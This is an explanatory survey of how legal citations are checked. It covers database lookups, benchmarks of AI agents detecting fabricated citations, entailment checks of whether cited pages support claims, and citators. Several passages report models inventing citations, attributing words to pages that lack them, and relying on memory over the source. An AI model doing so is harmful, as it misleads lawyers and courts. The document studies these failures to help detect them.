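Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. CourtListener's lookup failed for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Nearly all of these were presumably real. Most of the failures were Westlaw or Lexis citations such as "2006 WL 644442", which identify a decision by a number the company assigned to it. CourtListener may have the same decision without that number.

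A real citation can fail for other reasons. The lawyer may have mistyped it, as in a brief that gave 216 F.3d 659 for a case at 276 F.3d 659. It may be a short citation that gives only the pincite. For example, Liu and colleagues' agent looked up "130 S. Ct. 608" and got "not found" because the case, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, starts on page 599. The decision may also be too new. Palin (2026) explains in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* that CourtListener downloads opinions from court websites almost immediately, but an opinion has no volume or page number until a publisher prints it in a book.

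A citation that fails a lookup is much more likely to be fabricated if it comes from a chatbot's unedited draft than from a careful lawyer's brief, because fabrication is more common in the draft. Suppose a program checks 1,000 citations, and the lookup fails for every fabricated citation and for 10% of the real ones. If 1% of the citations are fabricated, 10 fabricated citations and 99 real ones fail, so only about 9% of the failures are fabrications. If 25% are fabricated, roughly the rate for the GPT-3.5 models, 250 of the 325 failures are fabrications, or 77%.

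Paying for a larger database doesn't fully solve this. In *Missing Decisions*, McAlister compared the number of appeals that federal courts reported deciding on the merits with the number of decisions in Westlaw and Lexis. In most circuits, at least a quarter of the decisions were missing from both databases. Most of the missing decisions are unpublished, meaning the court did not select them for the official reporter, but lawyers may still cite them.

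### LePhantomCite

Unlike a fixed lookup, an agent can search elsewhere when the database has no answer. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark released in June 2026, to measure how well agents find bad citations. It contains 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations. A thousand come from 245 of the appeal briefs, and the other 300 are statements by language models about what a case held, which the researchers checked by hand in Westlaw.

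The benchmark uses five types of error, all of which courts had found in real filings. The researchers planted them in the briefs as follows:

- For a non-existent citation, they combined a made-up reporter with a random volume and page.
- For a mismatched case name, they replaced either the name or the reference with one from another real case.
- For an incorrect pincite, they changed the page to an earlier one in the same opinion.
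- For a misquotation, they had a language model alter a few of the quoted words.
- For a misrepresentation, they had the model alter the legal statement that the citation supports. In one excerpt, parole commissioners act under "the Eighth Amendment's prohibition on cruel and unusual punishment", where the original brief named a District of Columbia statute.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can reveal the first two types, but detecting the others requires the text of the opinion. LePhantomCite therefore also tests part of the next check, whether the authority supports the proposition.

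The agent works in a loop, with at most 30 steps per excerpt. A language model picks one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation, searching the web or searching within an opinion. It then updates a written record that lists every citation, quotation and legal statement in the excerpt and marks each one as correct, hallucinated or pending. Liu and colleagues had first tried a design called Reflexion, which lost track of its decisions during long searches, and the written record fixed that. They ran the agent with five models on 390 excerpts set aside for testing. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, with Opus 4.8 and access to the web and CourtListener.

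The table gives recall for three of the six systems, with precision in the last row.

| | Errors in full dataset | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | 189 | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pincite | 177 | 18.9% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 167 | 78.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 416 | 60.3% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
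| All errors | 1,107 | 66.9% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | | 16.9% | 40.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but most of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code missed more than a third of the errors, but about three quarters of its flags were right. The better choice depends on the user. A lawyer about to file a brief can tolerate false alarms more easily than a missed error, while a court clerk who screens hundreds of filings may not have time to deal with false alarms.

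Access to sources helped GPT-5 considerably. Without any tools, it found only 58.2% of the errors, with a precision of 36.9%.

The 100% for non-existent citations reflects an easy test, because the planted ones name reporters that don't exist. A basic lookup rejects these just as it rejects "33 Umbrella 422". The citations ChatGPT invents have real reporters and plausible pages, so a checker has to distinguish them from real cases that are missing from the database. LePhantomCite has no planted errors of that kind. The mismatched names are a more realistic test, since they combine real names with real references, and GPT-5 caught all of those too. Claude Code missed about 16% of them, although a fixed program that compared names should catch nearly all.

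Claude Code's precision would also be lower on ordinary briefs, since about half the excerpts in the benchmark contain an error. If each flag concerns one citation, Claude Code's results imply that it wrongly flags about 6% of correct citations. At that rate, about one in six of its flags would be right in a brief with errors in 2% of its citations, compared with three in four on the benchmark.

But some of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes. The agent found more than ten errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, including the wrong volume number above and a quotation that had "jurisdiction over all" instead of "jurisdiction of all". The researchers corrected the answer key to count these as errors.

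### Where the agents went wrong

The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. The weaker models seem to have treated a failed lookup as proof of fabrication.

When a lookup failed, GPT-5 often kept searching. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the same case with the same number. Google Scholar had no record of the case, but GPT-5 correctly treated that as a gap in Google Scholar and marked the citation as correct. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through searches like this and left another 33 as pending. The pending label is useful because it shows a person with a Westlaw account which citations to check there.

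This kind of confirmation is weaker than finding the opinion itself. It worked for a 2006 case, but court filings now contain many fabricated citations, and a web search could return one of those filings as apparent support. Claude Code instead searched CourtListener for the content of the opinion, which can confirm that the case exists but not that its Westlaw number is right.

Wrong pincites were the hardest errors for five of the six systems to find, and the sixth found about half of them and about half of the misrepresentations. The main obstacle was missing information. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. In the *Mohawk* example, GPT-5 found both quotations in the CourtListener copy, which had no page markers. It searched the web for a copy with page numbers, found only other documents that cited some of the pages, and left the pincite as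 pending. The GPT-5 version tested dates from August 2025. Newer models may well search better, but they still can't read page numbers from a copy that lacks them.

The GPT-5 agent also reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and 36.7% of the errors it missed were ones it had not finished checking by then. The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations each, so a whole brief would need a far higher step limit.

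GPT-5 wasted many steps. On 39.7% of excerpts, it looked up the same citation more than once, usually after a search had failed. On 8.2%, it found a quotation in an opinion and then searched for it again in slightly different words. When the second search failed, GPT-5 sometimes expressed less confidence in a quotation it had already confirmed. Claude Code rarely repeated searches, but 21.5% of its calls to CourtListener were invalid because it guessed the tool names instead of looking them up.

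Another 30.6% of GPT-5's misses were reliability failures. The agent stopped before checking everything, overlooked part of the text that went with a citation, or gave its answer in the wrong format. An ordinary program could prevent some of these by looking up every citation once, before the agent starts, and not finishing until all of them have been checked.

### Who can look up a case

Judicial opinions are in the public domain in the United States, but no single free service has all of them with their official page numbers. Westlaw and Lexis have the most complete collections. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query. People without a lawyer are among the most likely to draft with a chatbot, but they are the least likely to have a subscription.

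The federal courts' own system, PACER, holds nearly every document that judges and parties file. It has charged fees since it opened in 1988, at first by the minute over a telephone line (Reitman, *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away*, 2026). The fee will rise from 10 to 12 cents per page for five years (U.S. Courts, *PACER Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027*, 2026). The limit for free use will rise from $30 to $40 per quarter. Judges' opinions are free on PACER, according to an older report (Omaha Daily Record, *Judiciary Doubles Waiver For Access to Court Records*), so the fees are probably a smaller obstacle to checking a single case than to building a complete free database.

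CourtListener is the main free alternative. Free Law Project's *Case Law* states that CourtListener has over nine million decisions, including more than 99.9% of the precedential case law published in the United States. This is compatible with its lookup failing to find 10% of citations, because lawyers also cite unpublished decisions, usually by a Westlaw or Lexis number, and the 99.9% covers only precedential ones. A database can also contain a decision but lack its official citation or page numbers.

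Much of the collection comes from Harvard's law library, which scanned over forty million pages from forty thousand books, as Free Law Project's *All the Case Law* (2024) describes. Harvard's data ends in 2018. CourtListener has the text of later decisions from court websites but often lacks the page numbers, so Free Law Project is now scanning the newer books. By April 2026 it had scanned over 200,000 pages, and Palin gave a target of 2.5 million by the fall. This should especially help with pincites.

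Courts could avoid the problem by giving each decision a neutral citation on release, which doesn't depend on a publisher's volumes. About 20 states do this. According to a summary by Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for court reform, a Senate bill from June 2026 would require neutral citations for federal orders and opinions, and a permanent web address for each filed document that isn't under seal. A program could then go straight from the citation to the official text.

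Canada already has something close to this for human readers. CanLII, a nonprofit database that the country's law societies maintain, offers free judgments from all Canadian courts, and its coverage is generally complete for cases after 2001. A "not found" result there is therefore much stronger evidence that a case doesn't exist. In 2025 Ontario's human rights tribunal wrote that checking whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". However, CanLII does not allow automated agents, so free citation checkers can't use it. CourtListener, by contrast, released a free connector in May 2026 that lets Claude and other agents search its collection and verify citations (O'Diah, 2026, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*).

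### Looking up a statute

Statutes are easier to check than cases if the program has the complete official text. A code is a single text with numbered articles, so an article number that isn't in the text does not exist in that version of the code. The program can also use the text to check whether a quotation is accurate. LawThinker, the Chinese legal agent, includes an article lookup of this kind among its checks.

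Ovcharov (2026) found in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* that a list of the statutes courts have cited is a poor way to check whether a statute exists. Ovcharov asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked whether the articles they cited appeared in an index built from court decisions. The first index had about 467,000 citation records, and 15% to 21% of the models' citations seemed to be fabricated. When Ovcharov checked the same answers by the same method against a new version ten weeks later, which had 331 million records, the rate fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

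The reason is that a small index leaves out rarely cited articles. If an index contains a random share *p* of all citation records, an article that courts have cited *k* times appears in it with probability

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an index holds one record in a thousand, an article with 5,000 citations is almost certain to appear in it, while one with 100 citations has about a 10% chance. Ovcharov used this formula to simulate a smaller index from the larger one, and the simulated scores were within 0.018 of the originals on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation used no information about which model was more accurate. Index size alone explained nearly all of the apparent hallucination.

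Ovcharov then checked the flagged articles against a register of statutes. For a fifth system, an assistant that searches court decisions, the small index had flagged 54 different articles, and all of them were real. They included six consecutive Customs Code articles on liability for customs offenses, which the assistant had cited in answer to a question on that subject. An earlier version of the paper had presented the rate of flags as a measure of hallucination. The rate had seemed believable partly because it was close to the Stanford results for American legal tools, but those results measured something different.

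The large index flagged only four articles from the codes. Two were clearly fabricated: Article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at Article 193, and Article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at Article 1308. A third, Article 210 of the Labour Code, was real, but no decision in the index had cited it. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code. The number falls within the code's range but appears in no edition in the register. Parliament may have repealed the article, or the register's historical texts may be incomplete.

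The low rates apply only to citations of 16 codes and the constitution, because the program did not extract references to other laws. Among these citations, the register of statute texts resolved every flagged one except Article 261. A complete register that also listed repealed articles, with their dates, would have resolved that one too.

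## Checking that the authority supports the proposition

A lookup can confirm that an authority exists, but someone then has to read it. All three authorities in the *Farris* brief were real, and the errors lay in what the brief attributed to them. Automated checkers usually treat this as a question of entailment. A text entails a statement when the text gives enough to conclude that the statement is true. Checking an answer this way takes four steps:

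1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Pair each claim with the passage that the answer cites for it.
3. Judge whether the passage entails the claim.
4. Report the claim as supported, contradicted or not found.

"Contradicted" means the source shows the claim is false, and "not found" means the source doesn't show whether it is true or false. The citation fails in both cases, but a claim marked "not found" may still be true and only need a different citation.

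### Splitting the answer

Suppose an assistant cites *Ireland v. AMR Corporation* for the statement that the Montreal Convention gives a passenger two years from arrival to sue, and that the airline's bankruptcy extends this period. The two-year limit is correct, but the court held that bankruptcy does not extend it. A checker that judges the sentence as a whole will find plenty about the two-year limit in the opinion and may approve the whole sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a paper on general fact-checking, reports that models repeatedly accept a multipart statement because the evidence supports part of it. If the checker splits the sentence in two, it can approve the claim about the time limit and reject the claim about bankruptcy.

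But splitting a claim too finely can remove context it needs. "A passenger has two years to sue" no longer mentions the treaty, and it could be false for a domestic flight, where a state's own limit may apply. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), also on fact-checking, keeps the small pieces but restores the context by scoring each retrieved passage against the full original claim. Even with this method, a passage can support a claim when read alone while a condition or exception elsewhere defeats it. Legal texts often put the rule in one paragraph and the exception in the next.

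*CitaLaw* (2024), a benchmark for legal answers with citations, splits each answer and its source into the parts of a legal syllogism, so that a checker can compare each part of the answer with the matching part of the source. Legally trained people rated how well the citations supported the answers to a sample of 50 questions. Their ratings agreed with the model's at a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

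### A citation audit, step by step

*L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) describes an open-source legal agent and audits its citations claim by claim. The agent searches the web, and a component called the Judge Agent decides whether the results are good enough to answer from or the agent should search again, up to three times. For the audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered 100 multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam, giving a short justification for each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the justifications. Yuan and Wang chose a checker from another company so that the two models would have different training data.

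Gemini first broke each answer into claims, about six on average, and skipped rhetoric, conclusions and restatements of the question. It then gave each claim one of six labels:

- Supported: the cited source entails the claim.
- Partially supported: the source entails only part of it.
- Unsupported: the source opens but doesn't entail the claim.
- Citation unreachable: the link is dead or invented, or isn't among the documents the agent retrieved.
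- No citation.
- Verifier error: the checker failed to produce a label, which never happened in this audit.

"Unsupported" covers both contradiction and silence, so the audit can't show how many claims the sources contradict.

The checker's instructions also include the rule "Do not silently rescue a fabricated URL with adjacent retrieved evidence." The agent usually retrieves several pages, and one of them may support a claim even though the cited page doesn't. The system therefore matches the citation to a document by web address, or by similar wording if that fails, and the checker judges the claim against that document only. Similarly, a lawyer who cited the wrong case can't defend the brief by pointing out that the right one was in the same folder. Without this rule, the audit would measure whether support exists somewhere in the search results, while a reader who follows the link sees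 only the cited page.

Yuan and Wang compared three versions of the system: one with a single search, one with the repeated searches, and one that also repairs dead links.

| | Single search | Repeated search | With link repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 10.9% | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| Partially supported | 2.2% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Unsupported | 51.4% | 54.1% | 36.5% |
| Citation unreachable | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
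| No citation | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.6% |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 71% | 76% | 69% |

Repeated searching more than doubled the share of claims that were properly supported, but that share was still less than a quarter, even though the agent got 76% of the questions right. The same model got 74% right without searching, so its training evidently covered most of the answers. Its instructions were to use the sources "together with your legal knowledge", and many of the unsupported claims probably came from its training, with a loosely related link attached.

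A citation score can mislead because a system can improve it by citing less, as the link repair shows. When the agent finds a dead link, it looks for a new source that supports the claim and deletes the citation if there isn't one. Among claims that still had a citation, the supported share rose from 27% to 37%. But the share of all claims with proper support didn't rise, and far more claims had no citation.

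The low rates partly reflect the exam questions, which test the application of settled rules. Yuan and Wang also tried 50 questions about recent changes in the law, where the model needed the sources to answer. On these questions, the three systems that searched before drafting had support for about three quarters of their cited claims. GPT-5.4 mini with its built-in web search answered 90% correctly, about as many as the others, but only 23% of its cited claims had support.

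One person also relabeled 65 of the bar exam claims, with an AI agent opening the links. The person and Gemini agreed on whether a claim was supported at a kappa of 0.46, below the minimum of 0.55 that Yuan and Wang had set in advance. They disagreed most about which links worked. Of 20 links that Gemini had opened, 15 were unreachable during the relabeling. Kappa was 0.52 on the claims where neither had a problem with the link. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, and Yuan and Wang ask readers to trust only the comparisons between versions, all of which were judged by the same checker.

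### Real citations with the wrong page

An audit like this has no answer key, so it can't measure how many errors the checker misses. Verma made one by taking real citations, about 2,000 from court opinions and several hundred from Supreme Court briefs, and altering them. A model received the paragraph with the citation marked, together with the text of the cited page, or of the whole opinion if the citation had no pincite. It had to answer whether the citation was "on point" and explain why. There were three levels of difficulty:

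- Easy: Verma replaced the citation with one from an unrelated document. The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of these.
- Medium: Verma replaced it with another case that the same document cites nearby. Recall was 74% to 93%. This level exists only for the court opinions.
- Hard: Verma changed only the page number. Recall was 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

The table shows six of the configurations. Recall is for wrong pages only.

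| | Recall, opinions | False positive rate, opinions | Recall, briefs | False positive rate, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

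A newer model isn't necessarily a better checker. GPT-4o, the oldest in the table, had the highest recall in court opinions, but only because it flagged so many citations, including a third of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false alarms of all 14 configurations in both collections, but the lowest recall in court opinions. Every model did better on briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may state narrower propositions, which would make a wrong page easier to spot, but did not test this.

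The models' main mistake was to accept a page because it was on the right topic. Pages of the same opinion usually concern the same dispute and often the same statute. One paragraph in the test quotes a court saying that judges have a duty to harmonize a jury's answers where they can. Verma changed the cited page from 1464 to 1467, where the court discusses whether the jury believed a company's business reasons in an antitrust claim. Both pages are about a jury's verdict, and GPT-5 approved the citation, wrongly stating that the page "expressly holds" that the court must adopt a consistent view of the verdict.

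In about two thirds of the cases where GPT-5 failed to flag a wrong page, its rationale attributed words to the page that didn't appear on it. A lawyer who read the rationale instead of the page would have been more confident in a bad citation than before the check.

Many of the missed citations came with a quotation, and in 92% of those the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. An ordinary text search could have flagged them without a language model. The search would have to allow for badly scanned text and for the brackets and ellipses that mark changes in a quotation, and it could not check paraphrases.

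When Verma had GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering, its recall on wrong pages rose by 11 percentage points in court opinions and 18 in briefs. Its false positive rate fell slightly, but it still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions.

Verma also wrote a prompt that told the model to look for any quoted words, to judge the page itself and not the case in general, and not to claim that the page "expressly states" something unless the words or a close paraphrase are there. The prompt included an example of a page on the right topic that didn't support the claim. Recall on wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 points in court opinions and by 7 to 36 in briefs. For GPT-5 it rose even where there was no quotation, so the prompt did more than make the model search for matching words.

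The false positive rate rose too, for every model. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 16 percentage points more of the wrong pages in briefs but wrongly flagged 37% of the good citations, up from 12%. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, since its recall in briefs rose from 54.0% to 77.3% while its false positive rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%.

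All these rates depend on the assumption that the original citations were right and the altered ones wrong, which Verma tested on a small sample. Three legal analysts labeled 23 citations from each collection, including ten from each that all three labeled. All three agreed on nine of the ten from court opinions and eight of the ten from briefs. On average, their labels matched the assumed ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, but one analyst's matched only 70% for briefs.

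The paper also describes seven of the ten shared brief citations as medium-level alterations, although it says that level could not be constructed for briefs. It is therefore unclear how well the sample covers wrong pages in briefs. Some altered citations may still be valid, because courts repeat themselves and the new page can support the same point. A model that accepted such a page would count as missing an error, so the true recall could be somewhat higher.

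### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a brief has 40 citations and two of them give the wrong page. At the rates for briefs, the two models with the clearest trade-off would do this on average:

| | Wrong pages caught, of 2 | Good citations wrongly flagged, of 38 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 4.5 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, page-focused prompt | 1.5 | 2.7 | 36% |

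Claude Opus 4.6 gives the lawyer about three flags to check, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gives about six. If the misses are independent, Claude overlooks both errors in 21% of such briefs and Gemini in 3%. That reduction is worth reading three more pages, so a lawyer about to file should prefer Gemini of the two. With the page-focused prompt, Claude catches nearly as many errors as Gemini and raises fewer false alarms.

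The collection of briefs had at most 145 citations with a pincite, so each recall figure could be off by several points. That could easily reverse the order of models with similar scores, but it isn't enough to close the gap between 54% and 83%. A clean result is also weak evidence that any one brief is free of errors, because the 37 or so citations that Claude's ordinary check leaves unflagged still contain 0.9 wrong pages on average.

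### Short claims against the whole opinion

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the whole opinion instead of one page. Their benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about 85 decisions issued in 2024 and 2025 by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Each claim imitates the parenthetical that a lawyer puts after a citation, such as "(refusing to extend the limit for an airline's bankruptcy)".

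Real parentheticals almost always describe the case as supporting the point, so a collection of them would contain few errors. Demir and Canbaz instead used 180 parentheticals from real briefs as examples and had a language model write 849 supported claims about the decisions. The model, given the full opinion, then wrote false versions. About half of all the claims contradict the opinion. Some of these reverse the outcome, change "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", or credit the majority with a view from the dissent. Another quarter add something that isn't in the opinion, such as a precedent the court never mentioned or a plausible prison sentence.

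Seven models labeled each claim as supported, refuted or not found. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and all but one reached at least 90%. However, Demir and Canbaz used Gemini 3 Flash to extract the examples from the briefs and apparently to write the claims, which may have given it an advantage. They also report no human review of the labels beyond examining the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong.

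Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but a checker that approves a bad claim does more harm than one that confuses the two ways of rejecting it. Demir and Canbaz therefore calculate a false entailment rate:

> false entailment rate = bad claims labeled "supported" ÷ all bad claims

A bad claim is one that the opinion contradicts or doesn't contain. If rejecting a claim for either reason counts as flagging it, Gemini 3 Flash missed 3.5% of bad claims and Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, missed 19.2%. These miss rates are 100% minus recall. The models rarely rejected good claims, with an average false positive rate of 2.2%.

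Demir and Canbaz also calculate the false entailment rate for each kind of bad claim. Across all seven models, it was 4.3% for contradicted claims and 15.4% for absent ones. A model can reject a contradicted claim by finding one sentence that conflicts with it, but to reject an absent claim it has to establish that nothing in the opinion supports it. The models did worst on claims that named a precedent the court hadn't cited, labeling only 72% of them correctly.

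This gap depends heavily on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 49% of the absent claims. Without it, the average for absent claims falls from 15.4% to about 10%, while the average for contradicted claims stays at 4.3%. Gemini 3 Flash had hardly any gap (3.7% against 3.4%). Better models may therefore largely overcome the trouble with absent claims.

When Demir and Canbaz read the 27 hardest claims, they often found models relying on their own legal knowledge instead of the text. One claim describes an appeal from a conviction "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion identifies the offense only as Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a) and does not contain the words "leaving the scene". Most models labeled the claim as supported because they used outside knowledge of what the section covers.

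The claim is true, and many lawyers would accept the citation, since anyone can look up the section. Demir and Canbaz still count it as an error, because the model's task was to judge from the opinion alone. Their rule is strict but justified, because the model filled a gap in the source from memory and the label doesn't show the reader that it did. If the model had remembered the section wrongly, the label would have looked the same. Yuan and Wang forbid the same kind of rescue, though in their case the support comes from another search result instead of from training.

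Models have memorized a lot of law. In *Commit or Abstain?*, the strongest models picked a case's holding from five options about three quarters of the time when given only the case's citation.

### Why the two studies look so different

Verma's models missed between 39% and 63% of the wrong pages in court opinions, while six of the seven models in PARCEL accepted less than 10% of the bad claims. The main reason for the difference is that the two studies count different things as errors. If a brief cites page 1467 for a sentence on page 1464, the opinion still supports the claim, so a checker with the whole opinion would be right to accept it. All the errors in Verma's hard level are of this kind, and PARCEL has none of them. LePhantomCite included both kinds, and there too the GPT-5 agent of Liu and colleagues caught far more of the misrepresented propositions than of the wrong pincites,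 though this was partly because page numbers were missing.

When a citation gives the wrong page, everything else about it favors approval. The proposition is true, the case supports it, and a model that remembers the case will remember that it does. By contrast, most of the bad claims in PARCEL are false statements about the case, so a model that knows the case has a reason to reject them.

A claim in PARCEL is also only one short phrase, whereas Verma used real paragraphs. These can run to several clauses, and the model has to identify which of them the citation is supposed to support. This is hard for models even when they are writing the errors. Verma first tried having a model alter the propositions, much as Demir and Canbaz did, but gave up because the model often changed text that belonged to other citations.

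A wrong page wastes some of the judge's time, but the errors in PARCEL are more serious in practice because a misstated holding can change the outcome of a case. The high scores are encouraging for a checker that has the full opinion and gets one claim at a time. But a model generated the errors in PARCEL, and the mistakes in real filings may be harder to spot. Verma's medium level, which pairs a real proposition with a citation to a related case, is closer to a typical misgrounded citation, and the models missed 7% to 26% of the errors at that level.

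### Statutes

Both studies cover only court decisions. For statutes, the long-running COLIEE competition has systems decide whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code entail a statement from the Japanese bar exam. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes the 2026 winner, which combined the votes of several models and got 79 of 82 statements right (96.3%) when the organizers supplied the relevant articles. A simpler vote of nine models got 93.9% with the right articles supplied, but only 86.6% with articles found by a search, because irrelevant articles in the results led the weaker models to make errors.

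The three errors came from small words. In two, most of the models misread an exception beginning with "provided that" as negating the main rule. In the third, all nine models overlooked the difference between "all" and "any". Alshehri and colleagues also studied the reasoning behind wrong answers on earlier exams. In 19% of the wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the reasoning referred to articles the model hadn't been given, so models bring in outside law when working with statutes too.

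### Support by analogy

Entailment is a stricter test than the one lawyers apply to their own citations. In an example from Miller, a lawyer writes that a client with a serious medical need is entitled to treatment and adds *see* and a citation to *Estelle v. Gamble*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision on medical care in prisons. *Estelle* doesn't mention the client, so a strict checker would return "not found" for an ordinary citation. The word *contra* introduces a source that contradicts the proposition, so a result of "contradicted" there means that the citation is correct.

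A checker could adjust its test to the introductory word. It could require full entailment when there is none, allow a small inference after *see*, and look for a contradiction after *contra*. This doesn't work for *cf.*, which introduces an analogy. The checker then has to decide whether two situations are alike in the way that matters legally, which is easy for the broken arm and the broken leg.

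But Miller also gives an example in which a court noted that a crippling fear of needles may qualify as a serious medical need. Miller cites that decision against the proposition that a fear of spiders can't qualify. Two lawyers could both read the decision correctly and still disagree about whether it applies to spiders. One could argue that the two phobias should be treated alike, and the other could reply that only a fear of needles keeps a prisoner from getting medical care.

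Verma left such citations out, so the error rates above don't cover them. In a small additional test, Verma replaced correct citations with citations to related cases that the original authority had distinguished, meaning that the court had explained why those cases didn't apply. Recall was between 71% and 100%. These results suggest that the swaps are easier to detect than wrong pages, although Verma suggests they may be harder and there were only about 35 examples. False alarms were the larger problem for some models. GPT-4o rejected 74% of the valid citations in the matching set.

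People who know the law well can also disagree about whether a statement relies on an authority at all. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law read 1,015 pairs of a passage from a court decision and an article of a code, and judged whether the court had applied the article without naming it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, a kappa of only 0.33. The paper relates this to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that legal concepts have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of cases where their application is uncertain.

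Lawyers probably agree more often about ordinary citations, as Verma's analysts did, because judging a citation on the page is easier than recognizing an unnamed article. In the French study, a third annotator settled the 339 disputed pairs, so a model that gave the outvoted lawyer's answer would be marked wrong in a test built on those labels.

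## Checking that the law is still in force and binding

A citation can name a real case and describe its holding correctly but still misstate current law. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a jury deciding on a death sentence may not hear how the murder affected the victim's family. The court overruled that decision in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). A citation to *Booth* for that rule today would pass the first two checks but mislead the judge.

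An authority can fail this third check in several ways:

- A later decision overrules it, which means that courts should no longer follow it as precedent.
- A higher court reverses it on appeal in the same case.
- The legislature passes a statute that replaces the rule.
- The legislature amends the cited statute, so today's text differs from the text that governed the events.
- The decision is good law, but it comes from a court that this court doesn't have to follow.

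*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) illustrates the problem of amended statutes with an invented German case. On 3 March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver who smells of alcohol, without asking the judge on duty. Section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure then required a judge's order unless delay would endanger the investigation, so the officer acted unlawfully. On 24 August 2017, a new version took effect that lets the police order such samples themselves in drunk-driving cases. An assistant that relied on today's section 81a would wrongly conclude that the officer acted lawfully, even if it quoted the section accurately.

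### How a citator works

Lawyers check cases with a citator. The main American ones are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. A citator collects the later decisions that cite a case, along with earlier and later rulings in the same case, so it can detect a reversal. Editors or software then classify how each later decision treated the case, for example by following, criticizing, distinguishing or overruling it. Finally, the citator attaches a warning, usually a colored symbol with a short phrase.

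Shepard's takes its labels from a fixed, ranked list of phrases, while KeyCite uses language from the decisions, according to *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016). In a limited test, Kirschenfeld found the Shepard's labels somewhat more accurate.

A symbol on the whole case can be too broad, because an opinion often decides several points and a later court may reject only one. *Payne* let juries hear about the loss to the victim's family, but left in place *Booth*'s ban on relatives saying what sentence they think is right. Publishers also split opinions into headnotes, short summaries of single points of law, so that a reader can look up the later cases on one headnote. Someone still has to work out which points the later court rejected.

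A citator also depends on later courts to point out that a decision has been undercut. The Montreal Convention undercut the *New Pentax Film* decision in 2003, but the court in *Ross* only pointed this out in 2014. Unless another court had done so earlier, a citator had no negative treatment to report for those eleven years.

### How far citators disagree

In 2018 Paul Hellyer published a comparison of three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He took 357 pairs of decisions in which at least one citator showed the later decision treating the earlier one negatively, and read the opinions to check the labels. According to LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), all three citators agreed that there was negative treatment in only 53 pairs, or 15%. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. The true error rates could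 be higher, because the sample excluded any negative treatment that all three missed.

Much of the disagreement probably concerned mild treatment. In about two thirds of the 239 pairs that Demir and Canbaz (2026) reused in *Validate Your Authority*, the later court had only limited or distinguished the earlier case. In about an eighth, it had invalidated the earlier case or recognized that it was invalid. But the citators also made serious errors. Hellyer's sample included four cases that the Supreme Court had later overruled. Each citator gave at least one of them a milder label, and one citator did so for three. Such errors could spread to the entries for other cases.

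A lawyer can correct a citator's wrong label by reading the later decision, but if the citator gives no warning, the lawyer has no reason to read it. Using two citators should catch some of these omissions.

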